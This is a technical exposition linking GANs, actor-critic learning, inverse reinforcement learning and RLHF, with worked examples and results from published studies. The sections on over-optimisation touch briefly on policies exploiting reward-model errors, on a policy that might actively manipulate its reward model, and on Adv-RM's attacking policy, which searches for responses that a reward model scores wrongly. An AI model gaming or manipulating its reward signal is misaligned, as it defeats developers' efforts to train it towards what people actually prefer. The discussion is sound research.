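Suppose that dogs appear in 30% of real photographs and in 10% of the actor's images. Three quarters of the displayed dog images are then real, so the critic gives dogs a value of 0.75, and its gradient moves the actor towards drawing more of them. Once 30% of the actor's images contain dogs, half of the displayed dog images are real and the value falls to 0.5. If the actor overshoots to 60%, the value drops to one third and the gradient reverses, although the actor's average reward has been 0.5 throughout.

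Pfau and Vinyals use this to explain why the two networks become opponents. In ordinary actor-critic learning, an actor that follows a good critic earns the higher rewards the critic predicted. In the GAN environment, following the critic makes its prediction wrong, so the critic has to lower the value of whatever the actor has just moved towards.

This explanation requires the actor to learn through the critic's gradient. Pfau and Vinyals are discussing methods such as deterministic policy gradients, which handle continuous actions by passing the critic's derivative with respect to the action back to the actor. They attribute GAN-like failures to methods in which the policy optimises the critic's estimates directly. PPO's advantages, however, include the actual reward. In this one-step environment, that reward would be unrelated to what the actor drew, so PPO's updates would average to zero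 and the actor and critic would not compete.

The construction turns every GAN into a kind of actor-critic method, but the reverse does not hold in general. It applies even less to RLHF, where the response affects the reward and developers usually use PPO or a method without a critic.

### Stabilising techniques

Pfau and Vinyals hoped the formal connection would encourage researchers to share techniques, because both designs had a reputation for unstable training. The table gives their summary as of 2016. "No" means that nobody had shown the technique to work in that field, although it might work.

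| Technique | How it works | GANs | Actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing learning | Pauses one network when it gets too far ahead | Yes | Yes |
| Batch normalisation | Rescales a network's internal values using batch statistics | Yes | Yes |
| Label smoothing | Replaces targets of 0 and 1 with slightly less extreme ones | Yes | No |
| Historical averaging | Penalises parameters for straying from their past average | Yes | No |
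| Minibatch discrimination | Has the discriminator classify whole batches of samples | Yes | No |
| Replay buffers | Trains the critic on stored actions from earlier policies | No | Yes |
| Entropy regularisation | Adds a reward for varied actions | No | Yes |
| Compatible critic | Restricts the critic to a form that leaves the policy gradient unbiased | No | Yes |
| Target networks | Uses a fixed copy of the critic to compute its training targets | Not applicable | Yes |

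Minibatch discrimination and entropy regularisation are both meant to keep a generator or actor from settling on a few outputs. Target networks stabilise predictions that depend on the value of the next state, so they have no use in a GAN, which is a stateless problem. A compatible critic would not help either, because it would give the generator an unbiased estimate of a gradient that is always zero.

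In the only experiment they mention, they trained a GAN with a replay buffer of old generated images, and it failed to learn the correct distribution even in simple cases. A technique that works for actor-critic methods may therefore fail for GANs, despite the equivalence.

### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning suits tasks such as driving, which people can perform but would struggle to describe as a reward function. As Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the main difficulty is that many reward functions fit the same demonstrations, and a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour. People also make mistakes, so an algorithm that assumes perfect demonstrations may find no sensible reward that explains them.

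Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed in 2008, assumes that demonstrators choose better behaviour exponentially more often. For a language model this means

p_r(y | x) = exp( r(x, y) ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of exp( r(x, y) ) over all responses to the prompt. A response whose reward is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely. The formula is the RLHF optimum with β = 1 and a reference model that gives every response the same probability. RLHF starts with a reward and looks for the policy, while inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and looks for the reward. (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, argue that RLHF itself implicitly imitates the distribution of its preference data.)

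Training adjusts the reward function to make the demonstrations as probable as possible. The gradient of their average log-probability is

E over demonstrations [ ∇r ] − E over responses from p_r [ ∇r ]

Each update raises the reward of demonstrated responses and lowers the reward of responses that the current reward function makes likely. If the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, such as length or the number of polite phrases, training stops when every feature has the same average in both sets of responses. Many distributions could have those averages, and the method is named for selecting the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most random one.

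The obstacle, as in RLHF, is computing Z. Guided cost learning, which Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel developed for robots, estimates Z by sampling from a separate policy q:

Z = E over y from q [ exp( r(y) ) / q(y) ]

If two possible responses have exp(r) values of 1 and 3, Z is 4. When q picks each response half the time, single samples give estimates of Z of 2 and 6, which average to 4. When q picks them 25% and 75% of the time, every sample gives exactly 4. The best sampling policy is therefore proportional to exp(r), and training q to maximise its expected reward plus entropy finds this policy. Guided cost learning alternates between improving the reward function and improving the sampling policy.

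### The equivalence with a GAN

That alternation resembles GAN training. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) proved that the two can be identical. The paper uses costs, which are negative rewards, but the derivation below uses rewards. It considers a single prompt and writes p for the distribution of demonstrations and q for the policy.

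An ordinary discriminator has to learn the ratio p(y) / ( p(y) + q(y) ) from samples. If one can compute q(y), there is no need to learn that part. The discriminator can insert the exact value and learn only an estimate of p, written in the maximum-entropy form:

D(y) = ( exp( r(y) ) / Z ) / ( exp( r(y) ) / Z + q(y) )

Here Z is a number that the discriminator learns along with r. Write m(y) for half the sum in the denominator. This is the discriminator's current estimate of the density of an equal mix of demonstrations and policy samples. Up to a constant, the usual discriminator loss becomes

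log Z − E_p[ r ] − E_q[ log q ] + 2 · E_mix[ log m ]

Setting the derivative with respect to Z to zero gives

Z = E_mix[ exp(r) / m ]

This is the sampling estimate of Z from guided cost learning, except that the samples are both drawn from the mix and weighted by its density. The original algorithm also mixed in demonstrations, because the estimate becomes very noisy if q rarely produces a response with a high reward.

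With that value of Z, the gradient of the discriminator's loss with respect to the parameters of r is

−E_p[ ∇r ] + E_mix[ ( exp(r) / (Z · m) ) · ∇r ]

The weight in the second term turns an average over the mix into an estimate of the average over p_r. The whole expression is therefore the maximum-entropy gradient with its sign reversed, so minimising the discriminator's loss fits the reward function to the demonstrations.

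The policy's half of the match is short. Researchers train GAN generators with several losses, and Finn and colleagues add two common ones together, so that the policy maximises the average of log D − log(1 − D). Substituting the discriminator gives

E_q[ r ] − E_q[ log q ] − log Z

Z stays fixed while the policy trains, and −E_q[ log q ] is the policy's entropy. The generator therefore maximises expected reward plus entropy, as the sampling policy does in guided cost learning.

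### Does a language model meet the conditions?

The proof requires a generator for which we can compute the probability of each output. Language models meet this requirement because they assign an exact probability to every response, whereas image GANs usually turn random noise into a picture without assigning the picture a probability. Finn and colleagues suggested language as a possible application and noted that SeqGAN, an early text GAN, did not use these probabilities even though they were available.

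Text generation also suits the maximum-entropy formula, which Gleave and Toyer consider well-founded only when an action fully determines the next state. In a random environment, the formula treats good luck as something an agent can choose. In their example, a shortcut leads to the goal half the time and to a large penalty otherwise. The formula can predict that a sensible demonstrator will take the shortcut, because the lucky outcome has a high reward. Text generation avoids this problem because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same result. But the problem could return for agents that act over many turns, since users and websites do not always respond in the same way.

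For a language model, Z differs from prompt to prompt, so a single learned number cannot be right for all of them. The reward network can account for the difference by adding a constant to the reward for each prompt, which leaves the best policy unchanged.

It is less clear that the result should be called a reward. At the optimum, r equals log p plus a constant, so it measures how likely demonstrators are to write a given response. That is a measure of quality only if demonstrators write better responses more often. If most of them write passable answers and a few write brilliant ones, the inferred reward is higher for the passable ones.

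Finn and colleagues argue for using a GAN even when likelihood training is available. Scoring a response is easier than producing it, they say, so the reward network can be more flexible than the policy. A policy too limited to copy the whole distribution would then concentrate on responses that are likely under the reward network, instead of spreading out as it would under likelihood training. Finn and colleagues did not test the new discriminator, and their evidence came from earlier work on robots, where inverse reinforcement learning had copied behaviour that direct imitation could not.

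### Generative adversarial imitation learning

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced a similar algorithm, GAIL, that does not use the policy's probabilities. GAIL trains a policy to imitate the demonstrator directly, without searching for a reward function.

GAIL trains a policy to match the demonstrator's occupancy measure, which records how often the demonstrator reaches each state and takes each action there, with less weight on later steps if rewards are discounted. Ho and Ermon proved that inferring a reward by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and then training a policy on it amounts to bringing the policy's occupancy measure close to the demonstrator's. The restrictions on the reward function determine how the method measures closeness. With no restrictions, the two must match exactly, which is useless with limited data because the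 policy would have to avoid every situation missing from the demonstrations. If the reward is built from hand-picked features, the policy may match the demonstrator on those features and still behave differently. Ho and Ermon chose a restriction that yields the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which a GAN also minimises.

The algorithm repeatedly runs the policy, trains a discriminator to distinguish the policy's state-action pairs from the demonstrator's, and improves the policy using a reward computed from the discriminator's output. If D is the estimated probability that a pair came from the demonstrator, the reward is −log(1 − D). (The original paper defines D the other way round.) The reward is about 0.1 when D is 0.1, 0.7 when D is 0.5, and 2.3 when D is 0.9. The policy is trained to maximise the total reward over all steps, so it can learn to recover from a mistake by returning to situations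 that the demonstrator would have reached.

In GAIL the discriminator supplies the reward, whereas Pfau and Vinyals treat it as the critic. The two roles coincide in Pfau and Vinyals's environment because it has only one step, so there is no later reward to predict. When an episode has many steps, a separate critic can be trained to predict the discriminator's future rewards. Pfau and Vinyals point out that imitation learning then has three levels and contains both a GAN and an actor-critic method.

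*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains statistically why a discriminator can work better than hand-picked features. With enough data, training against a logistic discriminator is equivalent to matching a set of averages, weighted in the statistically optimal way, and the discriminator selects the informative averages.

For text, matching occupancy measures means matching the full distribution of responses. Each state contains everything written so far, so a policy that produces each partial response as often as the demonstrators do also matches them on complete responses. Ideally, then, GAIL reproduces the distribution of the reference data, as a GAN does.

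Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using expert policies they trained on the true rewards. On the harder tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, even with few demonstrations. On the humanoid task, it matched the expert at every dataset size, while behavioural cloning, the equivalent of SFT, never got above 60%. On Reacher, a task with an arm, behavioural cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL.

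These results came from small networks that started with random weights. GAIL also needed about as much interaction with the environment as the experts had needed to learn from the true reward. Ho and Ermon expected GAIL to learn considerably faster if it started from a behavioural-cloning policy. Pre-training and SFT already give a language model such a start, so it also has less to gain from GAIL than a randomly initialised robot controller.

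GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), is always positive, so the policy receives some reward for every step it keeps going. This may have helped GAIL on some tasks. Gleave and Toyer warn about this kind of bias and report that a constant positive reward is enough to produce competent-looking behaviour in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot used in GAIL's tests. In text, the same bias would favour long responses.

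### Tests of the exact equivalence

In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) ran what they believed to be the first test of the discriminator that Finn and colleagues proposed. They gave each method 50 demonstrations and averaged its scores over five runs; higher scores are better.

| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|
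| Random policy | −654.5 | −108.1 | −11.5 |
| Discriminator from Finn and colleagues | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1,358.7 | 140.2 |
| AIRL | −204.7 | 1,238.6 | 139.1 |
| Expert | −179.6 | 1,537.9 | 141.1 |

The discriminator from the proof did reasonably well only on Pendulum, the simplest task. On Swimmer it was hardly better than random actions. Fu and colleagues found that a discriminator that classifies whole trajectories overfits easily and that the policy learns little from it.

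Long responses would probably make this worse. Suppose a typical 500-token response has a log-probability of −500. The discriminator compares its own estimate of the log-probability with the policy's exact value, and an error of only 1% shifts the difference by 5. That moves D from 0.5 to above 0.99 or below 0.01, so small errors in r can outweigh any real difference between the demonstrations and the policy's responses.

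AIRL, or adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, is the alternative that Fu and colleagues proposed. It keeps the same form of discriminator but applies it to single steps:

D(s, a) = exp( f(s, a) ) / ( exp( f(s, a) ) + π(a | s) )

For text, the discriminator would compare its estimate for each token with the policy's probability for that token, so it would provide a reward for every token. A discriminator of whole responses can't do this.

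AIRL performed about as well as GAIL on these tasks and also produced a reusable reward function, whereas GAIL's discriminator ends up at 0.5 for every input. *Calibrating Energy-Based Generative Adversarial Networks* (Dai, Almahairi and colleagues, 2017) explains why this happens to ordinary discriminators. If the discriminator still scored some samples higher once the generator had matched the data, the generator would move towards those samples and no longer match the data. Adding the generator's entropy to a suitable objective counteracts this pull, so the learned scores can still differ between samples at the optimum. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity.

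Fu and colleagues tested reuse by disabling two legs of the simulated ant after training. A new policy trained on AIRL's reward scored 130, compared with 316 for one trained on the true reward, while the policy that GAIL had learned for the intact ant scored −59. To make the reward reusable, they had split f into a reward g and a second function h:

f = g + γ · h(s′) − h(s)

Here s′ is the next state and γ is the discount on later rewards. Under the conditions of the paper's proof, h becomes the value function. With γ = 1, f is then the one-step temporal-difference error used in generalised advantage estimation, so the discriminator contains a critic.

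Text doesn't meet one of those conditions. The proof requires different states to lead to the same next state often enough to link all states together, but a partial response has only one predecessor, the same text without its last token. As a result, many different splits between g and h fit the demonstrations equally well. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) applies maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to text one token at a time and reaches a similar limit, with the reward unique only up to changes that cancel out over a response. Demonstrations can therefore determine how complete responses to a prompt compare, but not how much of a response's reward belongs to each token.

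## Is RLHF a kind of GAN?

RLHF is not a GAN in the ordinary sense, although both RLHF and a text GAN can train a policy with policy gradients, using another network's scores as the reward. RLHF's reward model learns which responses people prefer, while a GAN's discriminator learns which responses came from the reference data. Standard RLHF also freezes its reward model before policy training starts, whereas a GAN keeps updating its discriminator. RLHF becomes more like a GAN when developers retrain the reward model between rounds, and a few methods also use a GAN's labels, which mark whether a response came from the reference data or the policy.

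### Comparing the parts

| | RLHF | GAN for text |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the scoring network | People's choices between responses | Whether a response came from the reference data or the policy |
| Scoring network during policy training | Usually frozen | Updated continually |
| Best possible policy | The reference model, reweighted towards high reward | A copy of the reference data's distribution |
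| Penalty for moving away from a reference model | Part of the objective | Absent from the original design |

A discriminator's training data can be labelled automatically, because the program knows where each response came from. A reward model needs someone to judge quality, and that person can prefer an answer that is better than anything in the reference data. A discriminator would give the same answer a low score if the reference writers rarely produced anything like it.

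The Bradley-Terry loss can train either a reward model or a discriminator, depending on how the response pairs are chosen and labelled. If the winner is always a human-written response and the loser is always one of the policy's own, the network is a discriminator. In RLHF, both responses usually come from a model, and a person can prefer either one. *RL, GAN, and RLHF for Language Models*, a short blog post, gives a reason for using model responses: human-written ones can be noisy and very different from anything the current model would write. The drawback is that a poor starting model produces two poor responses, and comparing them provides little information.

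### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. A is vague, B is adequate and C is excellent, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The table gives their probabilities under the reference model, under the best RLHF policy for two values of β, and in human-written reference data.

| Response | True reward | Reference model | RLHF, β = 1 | RLHF, β = 0.1 | Reference data |
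|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.18 | almost 0 | 0.6 |
| B | 1 | 0.3 | 0.29 | almost 0 | 0.3 |
| C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.53 | almost 1 | 0.1 |

The RLHF columns come from multiplying each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescaling so the results add up to 1. At β = 1 the products are 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, which sum to 2.79, so C gets 1.48/2.79, or about 0.53. The average true reward rises from 0.7 under the reference model to 1.35.

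A GAN that starts from the same reference model shifts probability in the opposite direction. The best discriminator initially gives A a 0.55 probability of being real, B 0.50 and C 0.33, so training moves probability from C to A until the policy matches the last column. The average true reward falls to 0.5, but the GAN has met its objective because C is rare in the human-written data.

This outcome depends on updating the discriminator. If developers froze it at the start, A would keep the highest score however often the policy produced it. Without a penalty, the policy would end up writing only A, well past the 60% in the data. (Researchers have since compared frozen and updated discriminators on language models, in work on generative adversarial distillation.)

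Updating an accurate reward model, by contrast, would make no difference, because C is worth 2 whether the policy writes it a fifth of the time or every time. The relationship between the policy and an accurate reward model is therefore not adversarial. In the environment that Pfau and Vinyals built to mimic a GAN, the actor's average reward was 0.5 whatever it drew, but an RLHF policy earns more by moving from A to C.

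They conflict only when the reward model is wrong. Suppose it mistakenly gives A a score of 3. At β = 1, the best policy for these scores writes A 81% of the time, and the average true reward drops to 0.31, less than half the reference model's average. New comparisons between A and C would reveal the mistake, and retraining the reward model on them would lower A's score. A GAN discriminator would similarly lower the score of any response that the policy writes more often than the reference authors did, but it would do so even if the response were good.

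### The KL penalty

The mistaken reward model also shows why the KL penalty matters. At β = 0.1 the policy would write A nearly every time, and the average true reward would be close to zero. A stronger penalty limits the damage from wrong scores, but it also limits the gain from correct ones.

In principle, a GAN has less need than RLHF for a penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference model, because the GAN's reference data already define the distribution it should match. In RLHF, changing the reference model changes the best policy.

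A GAN-style discriminator can also serve a purpose similar to the KL penalty's. *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes keeping the policy close to the reference model in its internal representations, the vectors of numbers that a network computes on the way to its output. Unlike responses, these vectors have no explicit probabilities, so the KL divergence between them can't be computed directly. The method instead trains discriminators to tell the policy's representations from the reference model's, and trains the policy to make them harder to tell apart. This adversarial training only limits how far the policy moves, and people's comparisons still determine which responses are better.

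### Optimising against a frozen reward model

If conflict comes from the reward model's errors, it matters how much damage those errors do. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* defines over-optimisation as raising the proxy score until it stops improving the true objective and starts to harm it. This differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure. An over-optimised policy can score well on new prompts and still do badly on the true objective, because the measure itself is wrong.

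Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they kept a tenth of these for testing. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the frozen proxies and measured how the gold score changed.

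They used two kinds of optimisation, PPO (usually without a KL penalty) and best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n responses and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy's parameters. This selection produces a KL divergence of exactly log n − (n − 1)/n.

Gao and colleagues set d = √KL, the square root of the divergence from the initial policy, and found that two simple curves fitted the gold score:

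best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the KL coefficient of the same name. The α term describes the initial gain, and the β term describes how quickly over-optimisation cancels it. Setting the derivatives to zero gives peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2 with a gold score of 1 and falls back to zero, its starting value, at d = 4.

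Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000 (a KL of about 6), and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (a KL of about 10).

Larger proxy models had smaller values of β, so the gold score declined less under optimisation. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

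At a given distance from the initial policy, the gold score was the same with or without the KL penalty. The penalty only made the policy stop moving sooner, as ending the training run early would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. The penalty can still be useful, because a policy that stops near the peak gold score does better than one that keeps going.

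Gao and colleagues explain the curves by separating two kinds of error. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with equal variance. Half of any gain in the proxy score is then real, and the rest comes from selecting responses whose noise happens to be high. This error means the proxy score overstates the improvement, but it can never make the gold score fall. They attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may continue to give longer answers higher scores well past the point where extra length helps.

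Neither kind of error involves an opponent. Gao and colleagues used "adversarial" only for a policy that actively manipulates its reward model, and they thought their models were too weak to do that. They cautioned that their curves might not hold for more capable systems.

### Later measurements

Over-optimisation can also occur without a frozen reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve describing over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model. The paper measures quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's response to the one in the dataset. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic fit.

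Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the gain in true reward grows roughly as

√( min( log M, K ) )

This result follows from a simple selection problem. Each possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses and carry no information about any others. The best of m such responses is on average at most σ · √(2 log m) better than a typical one, so no method of using the data can gain more on average. By a separate argument, a policy with KL budget K can gain at most σ · √(2K).

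The achievable gain therefore grows slowly with more data. When the KL budget is large enough not to matter, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the gain by about a quarter. The formula also implies that developers should increase the KL budget with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, while a larger one lets the policy exploit errors without any compensating gain.

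Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Their largest dataset had 300 comparisons for each of 1,000 prompts. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. They used best-of-n sampling and reweighted responses directly by reward, so it is less clear how closely PPO follows the same pattern. The theory also treats the rewards of different responses as unrelated, whereas a real reward model can generalize from one response to similar ones.

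Both studies with gold models probably make RLHF look safer than it is, because they only measure how far a proxy departs from another network. People also make mistakes when they choose between responses, and even a proxy that copied their choices perfectly would reproduce those mistakes.

### Fresh labels between rounds

The policies in the 2022 experiments eventually wrote responses unlike any that their reward models had learned from. A reply in a LessWrong discussion of GANs pointed out that a GAN differs in an important way, because its discriminator constantly gets new samples. The reply refers to the experiment as "our setting", so one of the paper's authors presumably wrote it, most likely Leo Gao, who presented the paper on the forum as leogao in *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*.

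The same reply described mode collapse, in which a GAN's outputs lose their variety, as largely unrelated to over-optimisation. The end states of the two designs support this. *PacGAN* (2017) notes that a GAN's only optimum is an exact match with the data, so a collapsed GAN has not reached its optimum. In the earlier example, an RLHF policy that always writes C has also lost its variety, but at β = 0.1 it is close to optimal.

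Repeated rounds of RLHF reduce the difference in training data between RLHF and GANs. In each round, developers collect comparisons between the latest policy's responses, retrain the reward model and then train the policy again. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2022 for a helpful and harmless assistant, because their reward models had little data at high scores and were unreliable there. Meta also collected comparisons from successive versions of its model while developing Llama 2 in 2023.

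Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit. Suppose the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is k times the gain from a distance of d/k:

R = d · (α − β · log d + β · log k)

Each doubling of the number of rounds adds about 0.69 · β · d. The correction affects only the β term, which describes the fall in quality on unfamiliar responses. Fresh labels would not remove the part of the proxy's overestimate that comes from ordinary noise. The formula must also fail eventually, since it implies that adding rounds could raise the score without limit.

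In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and labels from a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Most configurations used eight random seeds. Over-optimisation generally declined from round to round, but the gains became small after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. These diminishing returns have the same broad shape as the logarithm in the formula.

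The results depended heavily on what the researchers carried over between rounds. Training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked much better than using only the latest ones or a sample of constant size. Restarting the policy from the SFT model each round was reliable but limited how far it could improve. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation, presumably because training with a better reward model still has to undo what the policy has already learned.

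Another difference from a GAN is that old comparisons remain useful in RLHF. If people preferred one response to another in the first round, they probably still do in the fourth, whichever policy wrote them. A discriminator's correct output depends on how often the current generator produces each response, so training on old samples can make its output wrong. This may be why the GAN that Pfau and Vinyals trained with a replay buffer of old images failed to learn the right distribution.

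In 2025, Wolf and colleagues described repeated rounds of collecting comparisons as widespread in industry. In 2026, Aouad and colleagues described limiting the policy's divergence from a reference model as the consensus remedy for over-optimisation. The two remedies are compatible, because new comparisons make the reward model more accurate and the limit reduces the harm from its remaining errors.

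### Replacing new human labels with an adversarial game

Because repeated human labelling is expensive, *Adversarial Preference Optimization* (APO, 2023) avoids collecting new preferences by training the reward model to distinguish the policy's responses from "golden" human responses. The policy then learns to score well, and the two networks take turns updating. APO's reward model is a discriminator during this adversarial training.

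In tests with the Alpaca and LLaMA-2 models on a dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, the reward model's accuracy kept improving without additional preference data. The policies also produced better responses than policies trained with several other methods, including DPO. This is evidence that a GAN-style phase can help when human responses are clearly better than the policy's.

The method becomes harder to justify once the policy's answers are about as good as the golden ones. If the policy writes an answer better than the golden one, APO's label is wrong, and training lowers the score of the better answer. A person comparing the two could choose the policy's answer.

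### Searching for a reward model's mistakes

Another way to improve a reward model is to train a policy to find its errors. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes Adv-RM, which is adversarial in the robustness sense because the policy attacks the reward model by searching for responses that model scores wrongly.

Adv-RM needs a way to detect scoring mistakes without asking a person about every response, so it uses two reward models and trains the attacking policy to raise one model's score while lowering the other's. A response that the first rates highly and the second rates badly is probably strange, and at least one of the scores must be wrong. In a synthetic test with a gold model, the attacking policy learned to produce unusual responses that the targeted model scored high and the gold model scored low.

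Developers can add these responses to the reward model's training data so that the next policy can't earn a high reward in the same way. To check that the attacks exposed real mistakes, the researchers had two large language models judge each pair of responses in both orders. A response counted as better only if it won both times. Four human annotators also compared responses without knowing which attack method had produced them.

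Adv-RM takes about three times as much compute as standard RLHF. It can also miss errors that both reward models share, because a response that both score too highly causes no disagreement. Two networks trained on similar comparisons might well both score long or confident answers too highly.

In RLHF, the reward model improves by predicting human preferences more accurately. Unlike a GAN discriminator, it doesn't have to lower the score of a good response just because the policy produced it.

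### Pre-training a reward model to tell policies apart

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, start from the RLHF optimum and rearrange it to isolate the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log( π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

This gives a precise sense in which any reward model is a discriminator. An ideal discriminator trained to tell the optimal policy's responses from the reference model's would have log-odds, log( D / (1 − D) ), equal to the logarithm in this formula. For the three responses in the earlier example, with β = 1, D would be 0.26, 0.49 and 0.73. The log-odds would be −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, which are one unit apart, like the rewards.

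But this does not make RLHF a GAN. The optimal policy does not exist until someone trains it, so there are no samples from it to give the discriminator. Information about what people prefer must still come from another source.

Dou and colleagues' method, POLAR, first trains a network to compare policies in general. They collected responses from many language models and trained the network on groups of three responses to the same prompt, two from one model and one from another. The network scores pairs of responses, and the Bradley-Terry loss trains it to score the pair from the same model higher than a pair from different models. This stage needs no human judgments, because the labels record only which model wrote each response.

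A second stage adds human preferences. People rank three responses from best to worst, and the network learns to score the pair of best and second-best responses higher than the pair of best and worst. During policy training, the network compares each new response with a reference answer that people would approve of.

The largest version of POLAR, with 7 billion parameters, matched people's preferences on science and technology tasks 81.0% of the time, compared with 54.8% for a leading earlier reward model. Training with POLAR raised the average score of Llama 3.1 8B on 20 benchmarks from 47.36% to 56.33%. Some of POLAR's advantage may come from its access to a reference answer, which an ordinary reward model doesn't have.

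Dou and colleagues point out that GAIL is mainly designed for a single task, whereas POLAR is pre-trained on many policies and can then provide rewards for a policy it has never seen. POLAR uses a discriminator's labels in pre-training but does not need to keep learning alongside the policy, so there is no continuing game between them.

### An adversary that chooses the reward function

Theoretical work also uses an adversary to make the policy cautious about rewards that the data do not support. Many reward functions may fit the same comparisons almost equally well. Ordinary RLHF optimises one of them, even if that function gives a very high score to a response that people never judged.

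*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) instead proposes choosing the policy that does best against an adversarially chosen reward function. Let L(r) be the usual loss on people's comparisons, and let π_base be a baseline policy. For each candidate policy π, the adversary chooses r to minimise

η · ( E_π[ r ] − E_base[ r ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ) ) + L(r)

and training then looks for the policy that makes this minimum as large as possible. The constant η determines how much weight the adversary gives to making the policy look bad, relative to fitting the comparisons.

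Suppose people have compared A with B many times, usually preferring A, but have never judged C. The adversary can lower C's reward without increasing L(r), so a policy gains nothing by favoring C. Lowering A's reward below B's would contradict the comparisons and increase the loss. The adversary therefore lowers rewards mainly where evidence is weak. This can be roughly approximated in practice by training several reward models and using the lowest of their scores, an option that Wolf and colleagues included in their study.

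In the theoretical version, developers do not have to train the adversary as another network. Assume that one can swap the order of the maximum and minimum, which requires conditions on the allowed reward functions. For a fixed r, the best policy is then the RLHF optimum π_opt, and the largest value of E_π[ r ] − β · KL is the average of β · log Z. The adversary's problem becomes minimising

η · E_base[ β · log Z(x) − r(x, y) ] + L(r)

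The rearranged formula for the reward shows that β · log Z(x) − r(x, y) equals −β · log( π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ). The reference model does not change, so its part is a constant, and the expression reduces to

−η · β · E_base[ log π_opt(y | x) ] + L(r) + constant

The first term is the SFT loss on responses from the baseline policy. If the baseline consists of the winning responses in the comparison data, training raises their likelihood while fitting the comparisons. The SFT loss prevents the policy from shifting away from well-supported responses toward ones with uncertain rewards, so it has the effect of an adversary even though no second network is trained against the policy.

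## Do DPO and self-play methods still contain an adversary?

DPO has no adversary because it trains the policy on a fixed set of comparisons, and nothing in the training reacts to what the policy does. SPIN, a self-play method, has one because it trains each version of a model to tell reference answers from the previous version's answers. Its ideal end point is the same as a GAN's. In Nash learning from human feedback, a policy competes with a copy of itself to write the response people prefer. That opponent matters most when people's preferences form a cycle.

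### Deriving DPO

DPO starts from the same rearranged RLHF optimum as POLAR, in which the reward is β · log( π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used it to train a policy on comparisons without first fitting a reward model. The Bradley-Terry loss needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so the term with Z cancels:

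r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β · log( π_opt(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β · log( π_opt(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) )

DPO puts the policy in training, π, in place of π_opt and minimises the usual loss on people's choices:

loss = −log σ( β · log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β · log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) )

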